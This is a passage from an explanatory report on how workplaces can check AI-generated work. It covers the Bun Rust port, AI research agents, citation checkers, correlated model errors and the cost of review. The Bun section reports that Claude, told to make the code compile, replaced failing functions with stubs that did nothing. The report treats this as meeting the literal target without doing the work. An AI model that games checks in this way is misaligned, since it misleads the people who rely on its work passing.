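Other results on the same page can be checked without such a judge. In one test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the program must still pass its correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, which anyone could confirm by timing the program. Claude also made more than 800 fixes that Anthropic says cut one type of error in its service a thousandfold, which engineers could check by counting the errors.

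Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. Independent programmers could score a random sample of the sessions without seeing the Claude judge's scores. If the two sets of scores mostly matched, the judge's other scores would be much more convincing.

### Checking a million lines with tests

In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that were making Bun crash. The old version had 535,496 lines of code. The pull request for the new one added about a million, and nobody could have read them all properly in the 11 days the project took.

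In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between what Bun did and what it should do. The tests were written in a different language from either version of Bun, so they could run unchanged on both. Sumner merged the port after confirming that the tests were actually running and that all of them passed on every operating system Bun supports. He says he didn't delete or skip any.

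There was also a lot of review, mostly by Claude. One copy of Claude translated each file, and at least two others looked for errors in the result. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it contained errors. In one case they found plausible-looking code that Rust's automatic checks had accepted but that would have released the same piece of memory twice. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code beside the old.

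Sumner mostly dealt with mistakes by changing the instructions that had produced them. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, or turn into a program the computer could run, Claude replaced some of the functions causing errors with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Claude had met the literal target without doing the work, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of check.

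Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that added a file to a list and also checked the result. In Zig that line always runs, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users install, so a feature worked for developers and sometimes failed for users. Another came from a temporary number that nobody replaced. It reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit. The tests evidently hadn't covered either case.

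Other faults may remain undiscovered. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with a Claude tool and began fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. That had led to about 15 more fixes by July, which people reviewed before merging.

The port can fairly be compared with the old, human-written Bun, whose last release had 128 bugs that the new version fixes, by Sumner's count. He estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, while the AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Almost all of this is his own account, and he works for Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed one part of it when he found the unreleased version of Bun inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This shows that Anthropic trusted the port enough to ship it, but it doesn't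 show how many faults remain.

Few projects are as easy to test as this one. The old version provided the right answer for almost every situation, and the tests were written before Claude started the port, so its misunderstandings couldn't affect them. A team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with. If Claude also writes the tests, a misreading of what the customer wants can end up in both the feature and its tests, as in the 30-day discount example.

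### Research has no test suite

AI developers also use their models for research, where what counts as a right answer is often much less clear. Agents can do well when people decide in advance how to score the work. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

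In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on questions without a fixed score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of AI usage to write a paper on each. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

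The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and wrote code that reproduced every result. The experimenters only fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Yet the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Rerunning its code would confirm that those attempts failed, but they didn't justify the conclusion.

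Both agents could also get reviews from other AI systems. Across about fifteen rounds, the main AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Better checking would not have helped much unless the agents had responded by starting again.

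It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might reject everything, since both papers were bad. To find out, somebody would have to give it good papers as well.

Two papers are a small sample. The experts also knew an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with an OpenAI model went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. Their experts were probably more thorough than ordinary peer reviewers, because they had spent months on the same questions. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written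 papers and advertise the few that got in.

Outsiders often lack the records they need to check such work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code. Only 38% came with the information needed to reproduce a particular run, such as a log of the agent's steps or the starting values for its random choices. With the code alone, a reader can run the system again but may get a different result and be unable to tell what produced the first one. The paper also found a reported method for checking that findings were new in only 38% of the systems.

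## Which checks on people also work on AI outputs?

Checks that examine the work itself mostly work on AI outputs too, but those that depend on the author, for example on what the author remembers or stands to lose, work badly. The five features shared by audit, law, aviation and science include both kinds.

| Practice | Why it works on people | With AI outputs | How to adapt it |
|---|---|---|---|
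| Trace each claim to its source | The source doesn't depend on the author | Works | Find the passage, not just the document |
| Judge the case first | The reader isn't anchored to an answer | Works for key points | Write down an expected figure and a list of topics |
| Named owner signs | She will answer for what she missed | Works on the owner | List the checks above the signature |
| Reviewer can reject | She doesn't have to win the argument | Works | Let her return a draft without repairing it |
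| Log of errors | Staff learn where errors occur | Works for staff | Record the task and the model version |
| Ask the author to explain | Bluffing is hard | Weak | Ask for a passage or a calculation |
| Rely on track record | Skill changes slowly | Weak | Start a new record for each task and version |
| Threaten the author with sanctions | He has something to lose | Unavailable | Put the duty on the owner |
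| Get a second opinion | Two people's errors differ | Weak from another model | Look up whatever the models disagree about |

Some of these ratings have experiments behind them, while others rest mainly on argument.

### Tracing claims to their sources

Checking a citation against its source works as well on a chatbot's draft as on an analyst's, because the source's text is the same in both cases. But it is difficult to get people to do this properly.

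Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers think aloud as each spent half an hour on research they had already planned to do with a chatbot. Nine said they didn't trust such systems but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that this may never happen.

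Those who did check ran into several problems. One asked a chatbot for sources three times and got invented references in a neat academic format, along with the same two partly relevant links. Others opened real papers with titles that fitted the question and found that the contents didn't support the claim. Some searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the original. Another researcher checked only the second of four quotations, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and counted it as correct.

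The study is small and doesn't count the errors that the researchers missed. Many office workers may also lack the established ways of judging sources that academics have. But the problems suggest some simple changes. The worker can ask for the passage and page number while drafting, which worked for one researcher with an uploaded paper. She can search for a key term instead of a whole phrase, and she should treat each quotation as a separate claim.

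People who have to defend their work to clients seem to have worked out much of this for themselves. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2023 interviews with 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. It uses the term "release work" for making an AI-assisted draft defensible before it goes to a client. One sales manager found that a chatbot's answer was right but its links led to missing pages, and had to find other sources to support the answer.

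At a Kenyan law firm, a librarian checks with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament has changed a law. A partner tells the staff to treat AI output as a starting point and then go back to the statutes. The librarian's routine works unchanged on AI output because it checks a statement of the law against official sources, whoever made the statement. These accounts come from interviews, in which people tend to describe their habits at their best, and they don't show how many errors such routines catch. The interviews also took place when the free version of ChatGPT had no information from after September 2021.

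### Can software trace the citations?

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI can do some of this work. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts before 2022 and planted citation errors in half of them. They added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that language models had made about what particular cases decided. AI agents then looked for the errors using a free database of court decisions and ordinary web searches.

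There were five kinds of error. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a shorter account by the same researchers, explains that a database lookup can expose the first two, while detecting the other three requires the text of the decision.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of cases | Over 80% |
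| The name and the citation belong to different cases | A database of cases | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The decision with its official page numbers | 53% |
| The quotation is altered | The text of the decision | 95% |
| The decision does not say what the brief claims | The text, and an understanding of it | 83% |

Overall, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors with search tools and 58% without them. With search tools, only 41% of its warnings were right, so for every 100 errors it would catch 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, would catch 63 and raise about 20 false alarms.

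Unlike the three rounds of AI review that failed in Feldman's case, these agents open the decisions and compare them with the brief. But about a fifth of the decisions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which explains the poor result for wrong pages. The agents can also flag a real case as false when a search doesn't find it. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that the free database didn't recognise, GPT-5 flagged 25% as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66%.

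The results could be worse in real use. About a quarter of the citations in the data set contained an error, and in a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false. Liu and colleagues also used short excerpts, whereas the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations. But the agents did find more than ten mistakes in the original briefs that the human authors had missed.

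A law firm could reasonably run such a tool on every draft and have a person look up whatever it flags. The person should also read the cases the argument depends on, flagged or not, because GPT-5 missed about 16% of the errors and Claude Code about 37%.

### Judging the case first

People who have seen an answer tend to stay close to it, as doctors and laypeople did when they saw an AI's recommendation before forming their own view. A second doctor avoids this problem by examining the patient before reading the first doctor's diagnosis. Forming a view first should also work for checking AI outputs, because it changes what the checker knows, regardless of who or what produced the answer.

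In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion about food. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion. As a group, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People also liked the designs less, so a workplace can expect staff to skip such steps unless the process requires them.

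Before reading a 30-page report, a reviewer can spend five minutes writing down roughly what the main figure should be and what the report should cover, though they can't write a full version of their own. The list helps them notice omissions, such as a penalty clause missing from a contract summary.

The reviewer may also want to use AI to look for errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested this kind of AI use on published social science. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to rerun a study's analysis, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the result. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. The remaining teams had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

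| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. After adjusting for differences between the teams, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that human-only teams found about one more major error than AI-assisted teams (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

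It isn't clear why having ChatGPT would make people find fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some teams may have left part of the responsibility to the AI. Time spent writing prompts would also have left teams less time to read the code.

The result is also less certain than the averages suggest, because the advantage may depend heavily on the human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program. Those teams found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. Human-only and AI-assisted teams did not differ significantly in the share of known errors they missed, which averaged about 85% across all teams. The experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the results, especially those for AI-led teams, are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

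The teams were checking work by people. No group first read the code without AI and then used ChatGPT, so the study doesn't test the order of the steps. Still, it gives reviewers some reason to do a first reading without AI, particularly for errors that would change the conclusion, and then use AI for routine problems.

### Signing, rejecting and keeping a log

People check what they sign because they will have to answer for what they missed. Requiring a signature still works when a chatbot wrote the draft, since the signer can still get into trouble. In a flight simulator experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation-bias errors than the others.

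However, having to sign the Chicago motion wasn't enough to make Mason check the cases in it. A signature is more useful if the owner signs for specific checks, such as "I opened all 14 cited decisions and read the cited pages." Few people would sign that without opening any of the decisions, and the next reader can also see what hasn't been checked.

The owner must be able to do the checks. A trainer in the Nigerian power sector told Abdulhamid and colleagues that people should use AI within their own field, because outside it they can't review the output. Some of the businesses also didn't let AI make certain decisions. A manager at a printing and design company said AI might spot a pattern in the finances that people had missed, but would never make a financial decision.

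Reviewers who can reject drafts may find it easier to reject those written by AI, because a chatbot doesn't take offence, though the colleague who submitted the draft might. At an outdoor recreation company in the Kenyan and Nigerian study, someone has to check the facts in a chatbot's text before staff can copy it into company documents.

Rejecting a draft also works on AI outputs, but it needs two changes. First, the reviewer should be able to return a draft without correcting it herself, because people in the experiment on emissions figures objected less when they had to type in the right answer. Second, she needs to know what changed in the new version. An analyst revising a memo usually leaves the correct parts alone, but a chatbot may rewrite them. One lawyer challenged a chatbot's answer, got a different one, and asked which to believe. If the memo's owner has the chatbot redraft the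 whole memo, the earlier checks no longer apply to any of it.

A log of errors helps people learn where mistakes tend to happen. A colleague who hears about his mistake will probably remember it, but a chatbot generally won't carry the correction over to other users' conversations unless someone changes its instructions, so the log is mainly for the staff. Some evidence suggests it could help them, since people caught more of an AI system's errors when they had a description of where it tended to fail. A log can also help stop the same mistake from recurring, as Sumner's changes to Claude's instructions during the Bun project show.

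Each log entry should record the task, the model and its version, the error, and the check that caught it. The log contains only errors that somebody found, so a short log can mean good work or poor checking. Telling these apart takes other methods, such as planting errors.

### Asking the author to explain

If the manager doubts the €40 million figure, she can ask her analyst how he got it. He remembers roughly what he did, and if he made the number up, he will struggle with the third or fourth question.

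A manager who questions a chatbot about a figure learns little from a good explanation, because the chatbot can keep answering follow-up questions fluently even if the figure is false. She doesn't learn much more from a retraction, since the chatbot may abandon a correct answer when she sounds doubtful.

The academics in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study got mixed results from follow-up questions. One asked Microsoft's Copilot why it had called an argument deductive, got no clear answer, and went back to a paper they already knew. Another asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula but didn't trust its arithmetic, and recalculated the values in a programming tool.

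The second researcher's approach was better. A worker can ask for something she can check independently, such as a page number, a data file or each step of a calculation, instead of asking why an answer is right. The steps are useful even if the model reached the answer another way, as long as somebody redoes them.

### Track records and sanctions

The analyst's past estimates are good evidence about his next one because people's skills usually change slowly, but a model's skills can change overnight. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the free default at some point between 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses.

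| Version | Invented or mismatched citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 15 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, early versions | About 25% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 64% |

(The last column assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster, fewer briefs would contain one.)

A lawyer who came to trust the mid-2024 version would have faced more than five times the error rate with GPT-5.1, without changing how she worked. These were free versions, so paid legal tools may do better, and the count leaves out misquotations and misread decisions. The experiment ends in late 2025 and doesn't rule out Charlotin's view that better models and tools explain the recent fall in court cases about invented citations.

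A track record is still useful if the company keeps one for each kind of task and starts a new one when the model changes. The academic who checked one quotation and skipped the others was relying on a single result.

Sanctions can't deter a model, which has no licence, salary or reputation to lose. Its developer may lose customers and reputation if the model invents too many court cases, which gives the developer a reason to reduce errors in general. But that doesn't make the model take extra care with a brief when a client's home depends on it, as the threat of disbarment might make a lawyer do.

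A workplace can sanction the owner instead, but this helps only if she can check the output. Liu and colleagues note that Americans without a lawyer often can't afford the commercial databases that would show whether a case exists. In Canada, where a free database covers most court decisions, one tribunal said that checking takes only a simple search. An employer who holds staff responsible for AI errors should first make sure they can open the sources.

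### A second opinion from another model

Suppose two people check a report, and each misses 20% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, only 4% escape both ($0.2\times0.2=0.04$). If they tend to miss the same errors, more get through. The share that escapes both is

$$q^2+\rho q(1-q)$$

where *q* is the share that each checker misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is

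$$0.04+0.5\times0.2\times0.8=0.12$$

The first checker misses 20 errors in every 100. The second catches 8 of those, so 12% of the errors escape. An independent second checker would catch 16, and a third as many errors (4%) would escape.

The formula applies to people too, and two partners at the same firm may well overlook the same things. But there is good evidence that AI models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

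Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to each of 400 questions. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three was right 93% of the time, barely better than one model alone. With independent errors, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

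Getting the second opinion from another company's model doesn't seem to help much. In the same study, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models. Using a different kind of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

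These correlations may be somewhat too high. Researchers count an answer as an error when it differs from the answer key, so if the key is wrong, all the good models will seem to make the same mistake. If 4% of the key were wrong and each model independently made real mistakes on another 4% of questions, the measured correlation would still be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that mistakes in the key made little difference to their results, but they tested ten weaker models, whose real errors would far outnumber those caused by a wrong key. Choosing the better of two answers is also different from finding a wrong number in a memo, so 0.56 is a rough guide at best.

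A weaker model makes different mistakes. The correlation between the errors of the leading models and those of some small, freely available ones was only 0.07. On Hossain and colleagues' figures, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of questions, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model paired with a small one. But the second pair would disagree on roughly 35% of questions instead of 11%, and settling those disagreements is probably too much work for such a small gain.

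A second opinion from another AI tool is most useful when it disagrees with the first. A financial consultant in the Kenyan and Nigerian study gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers. If the figures differ, at least one must be wrong, and the consultant knows what to look up. But the tools may also agree because they all made the same mistake. A second model is cheap and catches some errors, so it is a reasonable addition to a person who checks the source, but a poor replacement for one. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the models on a small set of questions with trusted answers, which would show a company which mistakes its models share.

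### A memo with twelve claims

Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to draft a memo about opening an office in Warsaw, and the draft makes twelve factual claims. The analyst is the memo's named owner, and a colleague in the finance department is the reviewer.

Before she opens the memo, the reviewer makes her own estimate of the market. She assumes that Poland has 200,000 hospital beds and that hospitals rent 5% of them at €5 a day:

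$$200{,}000\times0.05\times5\times365\approx €18\text{ million}$$

She also writes down three things that the memo should cover, including what the largest hospital group plans to do.

Meanwhile the analyst numbers the claims, gets a source and a passage for each from the chatbot, and opens the sources himself. He marks each claim as supported, refuted or not found, the three verdicts in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a collection of 3,396 test claims about court decisions. "Not found" is for claims that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, such as a plausible filing date that the decision never mentions. Such a claim may be true, but the analyst needs another source for it.

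| | Claim | Analyst's verdict | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals spend €40 million a year on rented beds | Supported | Refuted |
| 2 | The rental market is growing by 8% a year | Supported | Not found |
| 3 | Poland has 900 hospitals | Supported | Supported |
| 4 | The largest group runs 40 of them | Supported | Supported |
| 5 | Its rental contract ends next June | Supported | Supported |
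| 6 | Only two competitors rent out beds | Not found | Not found |
| 7 | The usual price is €5 a day | Supported | Supported |
| 8 | Large contracts require a public tender | Supported | Supported |
| 9 | A tender takes four months on average | Not found | Not found |
| 10 | An office would cost €60,000 a year | Supported | Supported |
| 11 | Staff would cost €150,000 a year | Supported | Supported |
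| 12 | The office would pay for itself in three years | Supported | Refuted |

The analyst finds that the source for claim 9 doesn't exist and that the source for claim 6 lists two competitors but doesn't rule out others. He passes claim 1 because the trade report contains the €40 million figure.

The reviewer sees that €40 million is more than twice her own estimate. Her estimate is crude, but at €5 a day the memo's figure would mean that hospitals rent about 22,000 beds, or 11% of the total. She opens the trade report and sees from the heading above the number that it covers both rented and purchased beds. Rentals alone come to €22 million. The 8% growth rate is also for the combined market, so the report has no growth rate for rentals.

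She then recalculates claim 12. The memo assumes that the company will win 5% of the market, keep 20% of its revenue after supplying the beds, and spend €570,000 on setting up. With a €40 million market, the office would earn €400,000 a year and cost €210,000 to run, leaving €190,000 a year, enough to recover the set-up cost in three years. With a €22 million market, it would earn €220,000 and have €10,000 left, so recovering the set-up cost would take 57 years.

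The reviewer rejects the memo. The analyst corrects claims 1 and 12 by hand, because he would have to check everything again if the chatbot wrote a new draft. He deletes claims 2 and 9, and replaces claim 6 with a list of companies that the public procurement database shows have won tenders. He then signs a statement that he opened the source for each of the ten remaining claims, read the passage and its heading, and redid the calculation. He also notes in the statement that nobody has tested the assumption of a 5% market share.

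He logs the chatbot's version and the misread total, and notes that his own check missed the error. The next person to ask for a market estimate can then start by checking what the total includes.

If the reviewer had asked a second chatbot whether the trade report supported claim 1, the chatbot might have found the same €40 million and agreed. Tracing the claim wasn't enough either until somebody had a reason to doubt the number. None of these steps will reveal an error in the trade report itself, so the manager may still want to call three Polish hospitals.

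## How much checking can a workplace afford and keep up?

Checking the twelve claims in the Warsaw memo might take the analyst and his reviewer half a day between them. Their time is a small expense compared with the €570,000 it would cost to set up the office, but the company can't spend half a day on every email and summary that a chatbot drafts. It has to choose which outputs to check and how thoroughly, and keep its reviewers good at checking.

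### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth doing when

$$p\times d\times L>c$$

where *p* is the chance that the output contains a consequential error, *d* is the check's detection rate, *L* is the loss the company avoids by catching the error, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose 3% of drafts contain such an error, and a specialist's 20-minute check costs $60 and catches 70% of these errors. If an error would cost $5,000, the check saves $105 on average (0.03 × 0.7 × $5,000), which is more than it costs. If an error would cost only $500, the check saves $10.50 on average, which is much less than it costs. The check breaks even when an error would cost about $2,860.

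The company can usually also choose a quicker check. Suppose a two-minute look costs $6 and catches 30% of errors. The table shows the average gain from each check, minus its cost.

| Loss from an error | Two-minute check | 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$1.50 | −$49.50 |
| $2,000 | $12.00 | −$18.00 |
| $3,500 | $25.50 | $13.50 |
| $5,000 | $39.00 | $45.00 |

When an error costs $3,500, the longer check pays for itself, but the quick check has a larger net saving. The longer check becomes the best choice only when an error costs more than $4,500. A second reviewer is harder to justify because the first has already removed most of the errors. After a 20-minute check, 0.9% of drafts still contain an error. If a second $60 check catches half of those, it pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $13,300.

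The rule leaves out several things, some of which matter more than the arithmetic. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little when other people bear the harm. If a chatbot misstates how much weight a hospital bed can carry and a patient falls, the patient loses far more than the company does, at least before any lawsuit. *L* should include the patient's injury, even if it never appears in the company's accounts.

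Errors can also repeat. A wrong sentence in one letter might cost $50, too little to justify a check. If staff turn that letter into a template and send it to 400 customers, the same sentence costs $20,000. The company should therefore check templates, formulas and shared code as carefully as documents in which a single error is expensive, even when each use is trivial.

The rule also relies on averages. A small firm might sensibly pay more for checking than it saves on average to avoid a mistake that would bankrupt it, just as people buy insurance. The rule ignores the cost of false alarms, too.

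The biggest practical problem is that hardly any workplace knows *p* or *d*. A workplace can estimate *p* from random samples and *d* from planted errors.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose the company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of its chatbot's routine summaries contain a serious error. It needs to check 149 randomly chosen summaries thoroughly and find no errors. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of such a clean sample would be just under 5%:

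$$0.98^{149}\approx0.049$$

Lower limits need much larger samples. Claiming an error rate below 1% requires 299 error-free summaries, and claiming one below 0.1% requires 2,995. If the company decides beforehand to tolerate one error in the sample, it needs 236 summaries for the 2% claim. It can't decide this after finding the error, because then it would be extending the test until it passed.

The figure of 149 is right only if the checker catches every error. If she catches only 70% of errors, a true error rate of 2% will appear to be 1.4%, and she will need 213 clean summaries to rule out the 2% rate. The sample also has to be random, because staff who pick the summaries may pick the ones they are proud of. The result holds only until the model or the task changes.

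Checking 149 summaries at $60 each costs $8,940, whereas checking all 10,000 would cost $600,000. But, as with validation, finding no errors in the sample doesn't identify which of the other summaries are wrong.

That makes sampling a poor choice where a single error could do serious or irreversible harm. Every drug dose should be checked, and so should every load limit in a bed's manual. Sampling is also unsuitable where somebody owes a duty for each document. A lawyer who files an unread brief can't defend herself by showing that 149 others were fine. If the company had only 30 documents a year, it would have little reason to sample, since it could read them all.

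For the rest, a sample mainly shows whether the company was right to stop checking everything. The PCAOB's samples also keep auditors careful. Sampling a chatbot's work mostly lacks this second benefit, though it may keep the employee who was supposed to check that work careful.

### Four minutes a draft

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who does nothing else can spend 16 minutes on each of 30 drafts, but only four minutes on each of 120. The software company whose engineers doubled their output had this problem. Its reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but approved far more changes without writing any.

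Giving every draft a four-minute check is often a bad use of the day. Suppose an error would cost $20,000 in 12 of the 120 drafts and $200 in the other 108. As before, 3% of drafts contain an error, and a four-minute check catches 35% of errors, while a 20-minute check catches 70%. Checking every draft for four minutes saves about $2,750 a day on average. Checking the 12 important drafts for 20 minutes each and leaving the rest unchecked saves $5,040 and takes half the day.

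This example depends on knowing which drafts matter. That is often fairly easy to judge; a contract, for instance, matters more than a meeting summary. The example also depends on how many more errors a reviewer finds with more time, which will vary. A reviewer may spot a wrong digit within a minute but need an hour to find a false assumption.

When reviewers are fully booked, their wages understate the cost of a check. Every 20 minutes spent on one draft is unavailable for another, so *c* should be the value of the best check the reviewer has to skip. A manager who adds a document to the queue as a precaution may leave errors in another document that the reviewer no longer has time to check.

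### Leaving the easy cases to the AI

The best evidence against reviewing everything comes from a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.) Participants could search the web and earned more money for accurate answers. For most statements, they also saw an estimate of the probability that the statement was true from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, which had no internet access.

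The experiment had two stages. In the first, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. This gave the researchers a curve, *V(x)*, showing how often people are right when the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at *x*. If people simply followed the AI, they would be right with probability

$$\max(x,\,1-x)$$

The AI should decide alone when people would be less accurate than it is, which happened when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Between those values, people improved the result. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

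In the second stage, a new group of participants tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate every time | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

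(The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.)

People who judged every statement with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone, and less accurate than a split in which the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. The split also saved more than half of the human time. Showing people the AI's estimates for their share of the statements made no significant difference.

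People spent roughly 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%. Their main problem was trusting their own findings too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would add only 0.1 points. The radiologists, by contrast, mostly gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but distrust outside advice more.

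GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 2026 revision combines the same human curve with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that was given web search. On this calculation, Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time, people judging every statement with its help 83.0%, and the best division of work 86.7%. Under that division, people would still judge 13.9% of the statements, but they would add less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Nobody has tested this prediction on people, who might respond differently to a better model. Sol's real accuracy may also be higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

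An office can't copy this method directly. The participants were amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement, and a specialist with the company's records might beat the AI more often. The experiment also weighted all errors equally. Above all, the AI's confidence had been calibrated, so statements it rated 80% likely were true about 80% of the time. The researchers did this by comparing the model's raw probabilities with thousands of known answers, whereas a chatbot's written claim that it is certain has not been calibrated this way.

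A company can calibrate the AI's confidence scores itself for narrow tasks, such as sorting invoices, where it has plenty of past cases. It then gets a separate *p* for each invoice, because a calibrated confidence of 97% means a 3% chance of error. Errors the AI makes with high confidence still pass without human review, so the company should draw its random sample from the cases that no person sees.

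### Planting errors

An office can measure *d* as the *BMJ* study did, by planting errors. A colleague takes 20 drafts that someone has already verified, puts one error in each, and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work along with some error-free drafts. The colleague keeps a list of the planted errors so that none reaches a client. Staff should know that errors will be planted, but not when.

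Airports have long done this with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the threat was fake. This gives screeners practice and lets the airport measure how often they catch the fake threats.

Research on visual search suggests that such a rate can overstate how well screeners detect real threats. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting threats makes them more common, so screeners may catch a larger share of projected images than they would if threats appeared only as often as real ones do. Planting may also help by keeping screeners alert, but only while it continues.

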